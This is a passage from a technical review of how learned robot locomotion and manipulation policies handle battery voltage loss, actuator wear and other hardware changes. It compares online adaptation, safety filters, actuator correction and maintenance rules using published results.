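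With common default settings, the robots often got worse, in what As and colleagues call a "downward spiral". The critic learned in simulation, so it overrates some actions on the real robot. The policy shifts towards those actions and takes the robot into states that are even rarer in the critic's data. The critic's errors grow in those states, and the next update shifts the policy further towards overrated actions. In a simulated version of the car with only a mild mismatch, the critic came to overestimate rewards widely as performance fell.

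Their analysis gives an approximate bound on how far one policy update strays from the update that a fully trained critic would have produced:

$$\text{deviation} \;\le\; \beta\, C\, q^{M} \|e\|$$

Here $e$ is the critic's error, $\beta$ the policy's learning rate, $C$ the policy update's sensitivity to the critic, and $M$ the number of critic updates before each policy update. Each critic update multiplies the error by a factor $q$ below 1. If $q$ is 0.9, for example, 90% of the error remains after one critic update and 12% after twenty.

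As and colleagues therefore updated the policy once per twenty critic updates, with a low learning rate. Updating both networks together failed to improve the policy on all three robots. They also recommend collecting data with the original policy before changing anything, which prevented a marked drop in performance on the quadruped and the car but was unnecessary on the arm. Training starts with an equal mix of old and new data, and the old data is gradually phased out. With these settings, the arm reached an almost perfect success rate after roughly ten minutes, including resets.

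These experiments are unusually thorough, but they concern errors that existed from the first day. On the quadruped, the team had restricted the speeds commanded in simulation so that the policy would have something left to learn. A policy trained on the full range transferred well without further learning. When the hardware changes, old data can still help, but it can also mislead because it describes a robot with tighter gears or a fuller battery. If voltage is not an input to the critic, recordings from full and empty packs will contain different outcomes for what looks like the same state and action.

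Dai and colleagues do most of the trial and error off the robot. They recorded about 30 minutes of real motion with 20 different policies and used it to adjust a neural network that predicts the robot's next state. They then retrained the walking policy inside this learned model. On hardware, the original policy failed all five trials with a 15-kilogram payload and all five on an oiled surface. The adapted policy succeeded in four of the five payload trials and all five on the oiled surface.

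The learned model can wrongly predict that a policy will work. When Dai and colleagues trained it on data from a single policy, it predicted steady walking for a new policy that fell immediately in a full simulator. Training on varied data reduced this problem, as did penalizing policies for entering states where the predictions from several copies of the model's final layers disagreed. Predictions also had to be short. On the slippery surface in simulation, policies trained on two-second predictions succeeded in 94% of runs, compared with 13% for those trained on twenty-second predictions.

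The time each method needs limits which hardware changes it can follow:

| Method | Robot data behind the change | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.4 s | Estimate |
| Kumar and colleagues | 0.5 s | Estimate |
| Song and colleagues | 150 s | Weights |
| As and colleagues (arm) | About 10 min, with resets | Weights |
| Dai and colleagues | About 30 min | Weights |

The estimates are too slow to track a voltage sag but could easily follow a battery through its discharge. Changing the weights, which takes 150 seconds, could in principle follow the discharge too. But a robot that did this every ten minutes would spend a quarter of its time on test episodes, so the slower methods are better suited to actuator wear.

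### Falls during learning

A robot that learns by trying untested actions may fall, which is what adaptation is supposed to prevent. If each trial of altered weights has a 2% chance of a fall, 50 trials have a 64% chance of at least one. That risk may be acceptable for a six-kilogram Minitaur in a laboratory, but not for a humanoid near people. Kumar and colleagues gave the risk of damage as a reason for adapting without new training data, since even three to five minutes of walking with a poor policy could damage the robot. Dai and colleagues collected data with policies that stayed fairly controllable, but their original policy failed every trial in both conditions, so the recordings presumably include failures. They list safer data collection as future work.

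One remedy is to make safety part of the update. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this with a KUKA industrial arm in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. The arm had to move to one of four targets and stay there without turning either of two joints past a safety limit. In simulation, they trained the usual critic to predict reward and a second critic to predict cost, a measure of how badly the arm will violate the limits. When the cost is too high, an update only reduces cost. When the cost is well below a set threshold, an update only increases reward. In between, the update combines the two aims and removes the part of each that works against the other.

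The arm then adapted to one target at a time, in ten updates of ten episodes each. Versions that optimized only reward learned to move faster, overshot the target, ran into the safety limits and did not recover. Versions that also used the cost critic stayed within the limits on average, partly by approaching the target more slowly, or not at all if it lay close to a limit.

This is an improvement, but the constraint limits the average cost rather than the cost at each time step, and the critic can be corrected only after it has failed to predict a violation. The arm could also be stopped safely at any moment, unlike a running robot. On legged robots, the update would probably also need a safety filter outside the policy. Practising slowly reduces the danger too, but it reveals little about a weak battery.

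### Concealed faults and lost skills

Successful adaptation can hide a fault that needs repair. Suppose a motor's magnets weaken by 20% and the policy learns to command more torque. The robot walks as before, but the motor needs 25% more current for the same torque and produces 56% more heat in its windings, which may weaken the magnets further. A policy may also learn to shift weight away from a worn leg, which makes the other legs wear faster. As with feedback control, the motion looks normal until the actuators have no reserve left.

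The objection is strongest against methods that change the weights, because nobody can diagnose a loose gearbox from a few thousand altered numbers. An explicit estimate can serve as a maintenance record if the module has learned to recognize the fault. Even a code that engineers can't interpret may work as a crude alarm. When Kumar and colleagues' robot stepped onto the oily sheet, two of the code's eight numbers changed, and they stayed changed after the gait recovered. For a policy with altered weights, engineers could run the original policy through a fixed, gentle test at every service and compare the currents with those from earlier tests.

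Adaptation can also erase skills. Josifovski and colleagues found that the arm improved on its current target but got worse on the others if nothing held the weights near their original values. Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L(w) = L_{\text{task}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^0)^2$$

Here $w_i^0$ is a weight's value after simulation training, and $F_i$ measures how strongly the policy's choice of actions in simulation depends on that weight. The penalty therefore keeps important weights almost fixed while letting the others change. Of the strategies tested, only the one that combined this penalty with the cost critic did better than the unadapted policy over all four targets together, but it also adapted more slowly.

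In a second task, the same method raised the real arm's success at grasping a box from 20% to 60%. That result comes from five training runs, so it may mean only a couple more successful grasps. The method also assumes that the real system lies within the range covered in simulation, and it cannot detect by itself that the system has changed, so someone has to decide when to start adapting.

A recharge or repair can suddenly reverse a hardware loss. A policy that has spent an hour adapting to low battery voltage may then issue commands that are too strong once the battery is recharged. The simplest protection is to store the original weights and return to them after every repair or recharge. For voltage, a better protection is to train the policy with the voltage reading as an input, so that it can adjust immediately without relearning.

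## Limiting or correcting actions outside the policy

Neither a frozen policy nor an adaptive one guarantees that its next action is safe, so engineers can add protection outside the policy. A safety filter, or shield, checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any it predicts to be unsafe. A correction layer between the command and the motor makes a weak or worn actuator respond like a healthy one. Operators can also demand less of a robot as its battery drains and its joints age.

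### The case for a separate layer

An engineer can write a limit such as "keep every joint two degrees short of its stop" in one line of code, but no single part of a trained network corresponds to it. During training, the limit is often one penalty among many rewards, so the policy may learn to break it occasionally to move faster. A filter outside the policy applies the limit to every action, whatever the policy has learned.

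The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes safety filters as independent of the policy. A team can therefore retrain the policy without redesigning the filter, and test the filter by feeding it deliberately bad actions. This independence is most useful when the policy keeps changing on the robot, because the team cannot test its future weights.

If correcting the policy's actions makes a joint respond as it did in simulation, the policy needs no information about the battery or gears, and the people who train it don't have to predict how the hardware will age.

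A filter for joint angles can be very simple, like the software that pulls back targets near a quadruped's joint stops. Collisions and falls are harder to prevent, because an action can be harmless now but leave the robot with no way to avoid an accident later. A filter therefore has to identify the states from which the robot can stay within its limits at all future times. For the descending drone in the earlier example, at height $d$ with a maximum thrust of $r$ times its weight, these are the states in which

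$$v \le \sqrt{2(r-1)g\,d}$$

Hidden hardware changes can cause errors in a filter as well as in a policy. From 1 metre up, the drone can stop a descent of up to 4.4 metres per second on a full battery, but only up to 2.8 metres per second at 14 volts. A filter that always used the full-battery limit would allow a descent at 3.5 metres per second, and at 14 volts the drone would hit the floor.

With many joints, the set of safe states also becomes too large to compute exactly. One standard method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, uses a grid of states. With ten values for each joint's angle and ten for its speed, a robot with twelve joints would need $10^{24}$ grid points. Filters for such robots usually predict motion a short time ahead using a model of the dynamics, and the model has to match the robot's present condition.

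### How Adaptive Shielding works

In *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, Kwon, Topcu and colleagues (2025) designed a filter that updates its model as the robot moves. They add to the hidden-parameter model a cost $C$ that equals 1 when a step breaks a safety limit and 0 otherwise. They aim to maximize reward while keeping the long-run fraction of unsafe steps below a chosen level $\delta$.

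The filter predicts the next state as a weighted sum of basis functions:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t)$$

The basis functions $g_i$ are neural networks, trained beforehand on a million recorded steps from simulated robots with different physical parameters. They stay fixed afterwards. The weights $b_i$ describe the current robot, and the filter fits them to recent transitions by least squares:

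$$(b_1, \dots, b_k) = \arg\min_{b}\; \sum_{j<t} \left\| s_{j+1} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_j, a_j) \right\|^2$$

As an example of the fit, suppose a cart is modelled with two hand-written basis functions, so that its speed changes in each step by $b_1$ times the command minus $b_2$ times the present speed. From rest, a command of 10 adds 1.0 metre per second, so $b_1$ is 0.1. At 2 metres per second, the same command adds only 0.6 metres per second, so $b_2$ is 0.2. If the motor weakens and these increases drop to 0.8 and 0.4 metres per second, the new fit gives $b_1 = 0.08$ and leaves $b_2$ unchanged. The fit takes little compute because it only requires inverting a $k \times k$ matrix. The policy also receives the weights as inputs, so one estimate adapts both the policy and the filter.

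The weights can combine only behaviours that the basis functions cover. No choice of $b_1$ and $b_2$ describes a motor that works normally up to a certain speed and then loses its torque. Learned basis functions could represent that limit only if the training data included robots with low batteries.

At each step, the filter first checks how close the robot is to breaking a limit. If the robot is so far from every obstacle that no single step could cause a collision, the policy's action goes through unchecked. Otherwise the filter samples several candidate actions from the policy, predicts the next state for each, and calculates a safety score:

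$$\text{score}(a) = \nu(\hat s_{t+1}) - 2L\,\Gamma_t$$

Here $\nu$ is the predicted clearance, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required distance. The constant $L$ limits how fast $\nu$ can change with position and equals 1 for plain distance. The margin $\Gamma_t$ allows for prediction error and counts twice because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle may both be wrong.

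The margin comes from conformal prediction, a way of turning past errors into a bound that the next error should exceed only with a chosen probability. With $n$ past errors sorted from smallest to largest, the bound is the error at position

$$q = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

For 100 past errors and a $\delta$ of 2%, $q$ is 99, so the margin equals the second-largest error. If that error is 5 centimetres, an action with a predicted clearance of 12 centimetres scores 2 centimetres and passes. If worse recent predictions raise the margin to 8 centimetres, the same action scores −4 centimetres and the filter rejects it. The filter therefore keeps the robot further from obstacles when its behaviour becomes hard to predict.

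Among the candidates that pass, the filter picks one at random from those with the highest scores. If none passes, it picks the highest-scoring candidate. The policy's training also includes a separate safety term that favours actions with low expected cost, so the filter should have less to correct.

### Results with parameters outside training

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point robot and car in Safety Gymnasium, a set of benchmark tasks. The robots had to reach a goal, press a button, push an object or drive in circles without entering forbidden areas. In each training episode, the simulator multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. The harder tests used factors of 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 and added hazards in most tasks.

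Adaptive Shielding had to infer the dynamics, while the six existing safe-learning algorithms it was compared with received the true parameter values as inputs. In the harder tests, it still consistently combined high reward with a low rate of violations, whereas the others tended to do well on only one of the two. The filter checked candidate actions in about 7 to 29% of steps and increased an episode's running time by 5 to 45%.

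The results in the supporting tables are less consistent. Kwon and colleagues added the filter and the safety term to two standard algorithms and tried 5, 10, 20 and 50 candidate actions on all eight combinations of robot and task. Violations fell in 19 of the 32 comparisons with one algorithm and in 24 with the other. Using more candidates did not reliably help, which Kwon and colleagues attribute partly to large prediction errors that can give an unsafe action a good score.

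The safety term may also account for much of the reduction in violations. When the point robot drove in circles, one of the two algorithms violated the limit in 13.4% of steps. The safety term alone cut this to 2.2%, and adding the filter gave rates between 2.0% and 4.3%. On the car's button task, however, the safety term alone left violations at 3.8%, and adding the filter reduced them to between 2.6% and 3.4%. The filter clearly helps in some tasks, but its separate effect is hard to estimate.

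Another simulated test, closer to actuator weakness, used a running two-legged model, HalfCheetah, with a speed limit and fourteen hidden parameters, including the gear ratios that scale joint torque. Training varied them from 0.7 to 1.3 times normal, and the harder test used values as low as 0.4 and as high as 1.6. The method again balanced reward and violations better than an algorithm that received the true values. But unlike a low battery, a weaker gear ratio reduces torque at every speed. Kwon and colleagues have also not yet tested the method on a real robot.

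### What the guarantee assumes

Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the long-run rate of unsafe steps:

$$\text{rate} \;\le\; \delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

The term $\bar\epsilon$ is the fraction of steps in which no action passes the check. If a safe action always exists, the rate is at most $\delta$, which was 2% in the experiments. If none exists in 5% of steps, the bound rises to 6.9%. The proof does not ensure that $\bar\epsilon$ is small, and Kwon and colleagues note that guaranteeing it is zero would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

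Even a 2% bound is a weak guarantee for a walking robot. A policy that runs at 50 Hz takes 50 control steps a second, so the bound allows an average of one unsafe step per second. That may be tolerable if an unsafe step means coming slightly too close to a box, but not if it means a fall.

The bound also assumes that prediction errors stay within the margin in at least 98% of steps. Ordinary conformal prediction ensures this if the next error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of past errors. A robot's errors don't meet that condition, because each state depends on the one before. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version that widens the margin after an error exceeds it and narrows it after an error falls within it. They keep the hidden parameters fixed during each episode. They also collect data for the first 100 steps without applying the margin, so at 50 Hz a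 robot would have weaker protection for two seconds.

Adaptive conformal prediction controls how often the prediction error exceeds the margin on average over a long run, but it doesn't prevent these misses from clustering. Suppose a robot walks gently and jumps once every 20 seconds, and the voltage sags for a quarter of a second during each jump, or about 12 of every 1,000 control steps. The method could miss on all of those steps and still meet its 2% target. The margin has time to grow as a battery drains or a joint wears, but not during a sudden sag.

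Another weakness of the filter is that Kwon and colleagues usually predict only one or two steps ahead, because errors accumulate over longer predictions. At 3 metres per second, a drone moves 6 centimetres in one 50 Hz step. A filter that checked only the next position would approve the descent until the floor was a few centimetres away, though at 14 volts the drone needs 1.18 metres to stop. Engineers can reduce this problem by including stopping distance in the definition of clearance, provided the filter uses the right maximum thrust. They can also predict further ahead. Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues do this with a learned linear model in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding (Student Abstract)* and report significantly fewer safety violations. A linear model is fast enough for real-time use, but it may fit poorly around the speed at which a motor saturates.

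Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if people trust the guarantee when its assumptions don't hold. They recommend using the shield as one layer among several and reporting how often it triggers. A trigger rate that rises over months on the same task would be a useful sign of wear.

### When no action is safe

A filter can only choose among actions that the hardware can carry out. To stop from 3 metres per second within 1 metre, the drone needs a thrust of 1.46 times its weight. At 14 volts its rotors can supply only 1.39 times its weight, so no action available to the filter can stop the drone within that distance.

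For a single linear requirement $\sum_i c_i u_i \ge d$, where each motor command $u_i$ must lie between $l_i$ and $m_i$, the test is simple. A safe command exists exactly when

$$\sum_i \max(c_i l_i,\; c_i m_i) \ge d$$

because the left-hand side is the most that all the motors can contribute together. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, derive an exact test for this kind of problem, along with a method for finding the safe command closest to the policy's own. If one motor reaches its limit, the method passes the remaining correction to the others. For twelve motors, and a proposed command that is itself within the limits, it finishes in at most twelve passes. General-purpose solvers have no such fixed limit, and when one of them fails, it may be unclear whether a safe command existed.

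The test is reliable only if the limits $l_i$ and $m_i$ are accurate. With the full-battery values, the drone would pass the test, but the filter would command a thrust that the rotors could not produce. The test also covers only the current step, so a robot can pass it and then fail it a moment later.

The right response to a failed test depends on the robot's body. An industrial arm can often brake and hold its position. A drone too close to the floor can only apply full thrust to reduce the speed of impact. A humanoid that is losing its balance will fall if its power is cut, so it needs a prepared response, such as a wide step or a controlled crouch. Those motions also require torque, so engineers have to test them on a weak battery as well as a fresh one.

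### Safe Deep Policy Adaptation on a small car

Xiao and colleagues had combined adaptation with a safety filter two years earlier and tested the combination on hardware. Their filter uses a barrier function $h$, a measure of safety that is zero at the boundary of the safe region and positive inside it. In each step, it requires

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t)$$

where $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. If $h$ is the distance to an obstacle in metres and $\eta$ is 0.1, a car may lose at most a tenth of that distance per step. At 20 steps a second, it can approach at 2 metres per second from 1 metre away, but only at 1 metre per second from half a metre. The car has to slow down as it gets closer.

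When the policy's action would break this rule, the filter finds the smallest change that satisfies it:

$$a^{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a}\; \|a - a^{\pi}\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(\hat x_{t+1}(a)) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t) + \epsilon$$

Here $a^{\pi}$ is the policy's action and $\hat x_{t+1}(a)$ is the next state that a learned model predicts. The model uses an estimate of current conditions based on recent motion. The margin $\epsilon$ must exceed the combined worst-case errors of the model and the estimate. When it does, the safe region is guaranteed, but Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that exact error bounds are difficult to calculate.

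In tests on a simulated pendulum, the filter's success depended on its model. Xiao and colleagues replaced the policy with random actions, so that only the filter could keep the pendulum within 45 degrees of upright, and added wind from every direction. With the adaptive model, the pendulum never crossed the limit. The filter failed for some wind directions when its model was trained on a single direction, or on a mixture of directions without adaptation. Training on varied conditions alone did not make the model's predictions accurate enough for the filter here, though it may prepare a policy reasonably well.

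The hardware test used a one-tenth-scale car that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle in the middle. Before the test, Xiao and colleagues refined the model with real data from driving in circles, which amounted to 0.1% of the simulated data, or roughly 17 minutes of driving. They compared the full method with a version that skipped this refinement, and with Rapid Motor Adaptation trained with a penalty for collisions. The car drove alone, dragged a cardboard box or dragged a chair, and the refinement data included neither object. The values are the share of safe runs:

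| Method | Car alone | With box | With chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, with refinement | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| Filter, without refinement | 34% | 70% | 45% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation with penalty | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The average share of safe runs rose from 33% with Rapid Motor Adaptation to 50% with the unrefined filter and 88% with the refined one, so most of the improvement came from a more accurate model. The abstract's claim of a 300% increase in safety matches only the chair test; the average increase was about 165%. The refined filter still failed in a quarter of the runs with the car alone, the condition closest to its refinement data, presumably because the real errors sometimes exceeded its margin.

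Both methods infer hidden conditions from motion. Xiao and colleagues' margin has to cover the worst prediction error in advance, while Adaptive Shielding measures recent errors and adjusts. This makes Adaptive Shielding more practical when nobody knows how far the hardware will change. Only Xiao and colleagues report hardware results, but the drag on their car came from objects behind it, not from a weak battery or a worn drivetrain.

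### Voltage compensation

Correction below the policy tries to keep the dynamics from changing at all. The simplest example is voltage compensation for motors that receive a duty instead of a current command. If $u$ is the duty that would suit a nominal voltage $V_{\text{nom}}$, the drive applies

$$u' = \min\left(1,\; u\,\frac{V_{\text{nom}}}{V}\right)$$

so that the average voltage at the motor stays at $uV_{\text{nom}}$. On a drone with a nominal 16.8 volts, a duty of 60% becomes 72% when the battery falls to 14 volts, and the motor behaves as before. A requested duty of 90% would need 108%, which is impossible, so the motor gets only 14 of the 15.1 volts it needs. No software can restore the missing torque without a higher voltage.

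The correction also depends on a fast voltage measurement. If the drive smooths the reading over a tenth of a second, it will undercorrect at the start of a brief sag and overcorrect when the voltage recovers.

Engineers can avoid the abrupt loss of authority by limiting thrust from the start. If the lowest acceptable voltage is 14 volts, they can cap the nominal duty at 83%, even on a full battery. The compensated motors then respond the same way from 16.8 volts down to 14, and both the policy and the filter can use one fixed limit. However, the full thrust of a charged battery is never available. For the drone in the example, the thrust limit falls from twice its weight to 1.39 times, so it would also have to descend more slowly throughout the flight.

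### Making a joint behave like its simulation

Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, extend this idea from voltage to the whole response of a joint. Most teams try to make the simulator resemble the robot, but Yamamori and colleagues train the policy on a simple ideal joint and then make the real one imitate it. The ideal joint follows

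$$I_{\text{sim}}\,\ddot\theta = K_p(\bar\theta - \theta) - D\,\dot\theta + f$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the policy's target angle, $\theta$ the joint angle and $f$ the external torque. For their arm they chose an inertia $I_{\text{sim}}$ of 0.1, a stiffness $K_p$ of 30 and a damping $D$ of 3.46, which makes the joint move to a new target about as fast as it can without overshooting.

On the robot, a controller in each joint calculates this ideal motion 500 times a second. A feedforward path computes the torque that a simple model of the motor would need to follow it, and a feedback path corrects the remaining error. The resulting joint angle is

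$$\theta = \left(1 + \frac{\Delta P}{1 + PK}\right)F\,\bar\theta + \frac{P}{1 + PK}\,d$$

where $F\bar\theta$ is the ideal response, $P$ the real actuator, $K$ the feedback controller, $\Delta P$ the relative error of the motor model and $d$ a disturbance such as friction. Suppose the motor delivers 20% less torque than the model expects, so $\Delta P$ is −0.2. If the product $PK$ is 9 at the frequency of the motion, the response is only 2% too small. Faster motions usually have a smaller $PK$, and the error grows.

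A third part, the disturbance observer, compares the commanded torque with the torque needed to produce the measured motion. If the controller commands 5 newton-metres but the motion needed only 3, the observer treats the other 2 as friction or load and adjusts the next command to compensate.

Yamamori and colleagues first tested one heavily geared servo on a slow back-and-forth motion, then a seven-joint arm tracing a figure of eight. They measured the average deviation from the simulated motion over five runs:

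| Controller | One joint (degrees) | End of the arm (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Factory controller | 2.8 | 37 |
| Tuned PD controller | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Feedforward and feedback | 0.15 | 2.6 |
| With disturbance observer | 0.10 | 1.3 |

These are large improvements, and the actuators were difficult to control, with gear ratios of 99:1 and considerable friction. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the factory controller is designed to reach the target angle, not to imitate a particular spring and damper on the way. Against the tuned PD controller, a fairer baseline, the full method cut the error on the arm by 72%. However, the observer increased the average speed error in the single-joint test.

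The team also ran a wheeled-legged robot up a slope and got a humanoid with a different servo to walk. Neither demonstration included a comparison with another controller. The humanoid's training also randomized joint stiffness, damping and ground friction, so its success cannot be attributed to the shaped joints alone.

The method should suit gradual friction wear quite well, because the observer cancels extra friction whether it comes from a new stiff gearbox or an old dirty one. It would probably help less with backlash, because the motor cannot move the limb while the gear teeth are apart. It would not correct a shifted encoder zero, since the controller would accurately follow the ideal motion around the wrong angle.

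The method does less to correct for battery voltage loss. Its last step clips the current to a fixed maximum, which the motor may not reach at low voltage. Yamamori and colleagues state that the method works only within the actuator's bandwidth and saturation limits. They did not test it with a low battery or a worn joint. In their single-joint test, the joint's speed peaked at about 0.9 radians per second, slow compared with a running leg. The controller also treats the joint's inertia as constant. That works for high gear ratios, where the motor's own inertia dominates, but not for the lightly geared joints of many quadrupeds.

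Like other feedback, this correction hides wear until the motor has no reserve left. But the observer's estimate also provides a continuous record of torque that the motor model does not account for. When checked against a torque gauge, the torque estimated from current was off by an average of 0.37 newton-metres on the arm's servo and 0.66 on the humanoid's. A 2 newton-metre rise in friction should therefore be clear in the record, though engineers would still have to separate the effects of wear from those of heat and load.

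### Operating limits and maintenance

The remaining option is to change how people use the robot. The simplest rule is to reduce speed as the battery drains. A motor can deliver its full torque up to the speed

$$\omega_{\text{full}} = \frac{V - i_{\max}R}{k}$$

For the example motor from the battery section, each lost volt lowers this limit by 10 radians per second. Many walking policies take a velocity command from the operator, so supervisory software can cap that command without changing the network. The treadmill policy that fell at 5 metres per second commanded no impossible torques below 3 metres per second, so at the voltage of those tests a speed cap would very likely have prevented the fall.

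The rule should use the pack's voltage under load, which a resting measurement overestimates. Before a jump, the robot can estimate the pack's resistance by drawing a brief test current, and cancel the jump if the pack could not supply the power. The robot should also keep enough charge to finish safely. A drone has to land before it loses the thrust to control its descent, and a humanoid has to sit down before its computer browns out.

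Technicians need to check robots periodically for wear. To recalibrate an encoder, a technician can move the joint gently to a mechanical stop or hold it in a jig, then compare the reading with the known angle. To check friction, the technician can let the joint cool overnight, then repeat the slow two-way test used on industrial arms. Using the same speeds, posture and room temperature each time makes the readings comparable between services.

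The interval between checks should depend on how fast a fault can grow. Suppose a joint becomes unsafe when its friction is 50% above the original value, and friction in past robots has risen by at most 10 percentage points a month. A joint whose friction is now 20% above the original value could reach the limit in three months, so an annual check would be too late. Because gear wear can accelerate after years of slow change, the interval should get shorter as the readings rise.

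Some parts need replacement on a schedule even if every reading looks normal. For parts prone to fatigue cracks, operating hours or load cycles are a better guide to when to replace them than friction. After any replacement, the team has to record new reference readings and reset the corrections the robot learned with the old part.

A robot should leave service when it no longer has an adequate reserve for its ordinary motions, even if it can still complete them. If a joint normally needs 12 newton-metres and can supply 20, a team might decide in advance to withdraw the robot once the available torque falls below 15. Fixing the threshold beforehand makes the team less likely to postpone the withdrawal. Choosing the threshold is difficult because the team must know how much reserve the robot needs to recover from a push or a slip. Finding this out requires tests on deliberately weakened hardware,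 such as a humanoid in a safety harness running on a nearly empty battery.

Such rules need no learned model and work with any policy, but they are slow and depend on people following them. A service schedule won't catch a connector that loosens between services, and a speed cap for low charge doesn't protect against voltage sag in a pack that looks full. Conservative limits also reduce working time, which gives operators a reason to relax them after a few months without an accident.

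## Where the approaches disagree and what the evidence shows

Operators who relax a limit after a few months without incident assume that a short record predicts long-term performance, but researchers have not settled whether it does. They also disagree about how much to vary the hardware during training and whether a robot can detect a hardware change in time to respond.

### How much variation training needs

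*Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, from 2020, is still the best-known challenge to wide randomization. Its team trained trotting and pacing policies for the Laikago, a Unitree quadruped, without randomizing the dynamics, and the policies transferred directly to the robot. Earlier work with the same robot model had needed adaptation on the robot for similar gaits.

The team then made one condition at a time harder and recorded the worst value at which the robot could still balance for ten seconds. They averaged results from three policies per gait in simulation, but tested only one per gait on the robot to avoid damaging it.

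| Worst value tolerated | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass (kg) | 9 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Controller stiffness (N·m/rad, normally 40) | 27 | 27 | 23 | 30 |
| Delay (ms) | 17 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Uphill slope (degrees) | 11 | 4 | 13 | 4 |
| Downhill slope (degrees) | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 |

These margins are large for a robot whose actual delay was usually under 4 milliseconds. But the pass mark was low, since a robot that stayed upright passed even if it ignored its speed command.

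Badly designed policies, which lacked a body-velocity input or used a controller stiffness of 160, failed on the robot with or without randomization. In the well-designed trotting policy, randomizing mass, inertia, stiffness and delay lowered the top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. Randomizing a single parameter with a known limit did help. Training with delays of up to 20 milliseconds raised the tolerated delay from 17 to 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot.

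The study did not test a weak battery or an aged robot. Its closest test was lowering the controller stiffness, which the team used as a proxy for motor friction. Lower stiffness also resembles a weak motor during slow movement, because each radian of error produces less torque. The real robot tolerated a stiffness reduction of about a third when trotting and a quarter when pacing. But lowering stiffness does not change the torque-speed limit or add backlash. The team also expected larger errors in running and jumping.

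Training a policy on a wide range of values does not guarantee that it will work across that range. In simulation, randomizing the stiffness between 20 and 60 raised the lowest tolerable value from 24 to 30 for pacing policies without a velocity input, so these policies failed at some values they had been trained on. Training for the best average score allows such failures because good performance at other values can offset them.

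Recent hardware comparisons also favour measurement. The Spot team fitted eight parameters and left joint friction and torque limits unrandomized. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* compares the two approaches directly on a Go2 carrying 4.7 kilograms. The baseline policy used the standard robot model with modest randomization. A second policy used the same model with wide randomization, and a third used an identified model with modest randomization. The errors below are relative to the baseline:

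| Task on the real robot | Wide randomization | Identified model |
|---|---|---|
| Forward jump | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Turning jump | 1.40 | 0.37 |
| Following velocity commands | 1.06 | 0.58 |
| Following body-tilt commands | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Identification performed best on every task, and wide randomization beat the baseline only on body tilt. The form of the motor model also mattered. Compared with ideal motors, a torque curve fitted separately to the hip, thigh and calf motors cut the forward-jump error by 45%, while a single multiplier on torque increased it by 30%. This supports the earlier objection to using motor strength as a proxy for a torque limit. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports informally that randomizing actuator gains had no clear benefit on the real robot.

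All these teams tested a robot in roughly the condition in which they had measured or modelled it. The case for more variation is stronger when the hardware leaves that condition. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, point out that randomizing a physical parameter has the same effect as adding an extra torque $\tau_\phi$ to each joint:

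$$M\ddot q + C + G + \tau_{\text{contact}} = \tau_{\pi} + \tau_\phi(s)$$

The terms on the left are the torques due to inertia, velocity, gravity and contact, and $\tau_\pi$ is the torque the policy commands. Ordinary randomization can produce only the extra torques that the simulator's formulas allow. Cha and colleagues instead started each episode by drawing random weights for a small neural network that turned the robot's state $s$ into extra torques of up to 50 newton-metres.

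Training with random torques was tested on TOCABI, a 100-kilogram humanoid with 100:1 harmonic drives. On a laboratory floor, the resulting policies tracked commands about as well as those trained with ordinary randomization. On a soft gym mat, the robot fell with every policy trained with ordinary randomization and stayed up with every policy trained on random torques. Another test, in simulation, added joint springs that were absent from training. With ordinary randomization, the robot collapsed under two of three policies and stood still under the third. With random-torque training, it walked at 0.36 metres per second, a little under half the commanded speed.

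The result from Cha and colleagues is good evidence for training with more kinds of error, as distinct from wider ranges for the usual parameters. It is indirect evidence about ageing, because they did not weaken a motor or wear down a gear. Their network also has no memory, so it can only approximate backlash.

Both sides may be right, but about robots of different ages. Suppose a motor's gain falls from 1 to 0.6 over its life. When the motor is new, a policy fitted to it commands exactly the torque needed. A policy trained on gains spread evenly from 0.6 to 1 commands about 22% more than that, according to the earlier formula for an unknown gain.

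| Actual gain | Torque error, fitted policy | Torque error, randomized policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | +22% |
| 0.9 | −10% | +10% |
| 0.8 | −20% | −2% |
| 0.6 | −40% | −27% |

In this example, the fitted policy is more accurate until the motor has lost about a tenth of its torque and less accurate after that, so a comparison on a fresh robot would always favour the fitted policy.

The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends identifying the robot first, then randomizing around the remaining uncertainty. This is sensible, but for ageing hardware that uncertainty includes future changes, which first-day measurements cannot pin down. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that training should resample each parameter on the timescale at which it actually varies, which supports the earlier case for simulating voltage sag within an episode.

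A team could settle the dispute by training three policies for the same robot, one fitted to it, one moderately randomized and one widely randomized, then testing all three while weakening the motors in measured steps. The step at which the policies' ranking changes would show how much variation to include in training for a given service life.

### Whether a robot can detect a change in time

The times reported so far range from a quarter of a second to years:

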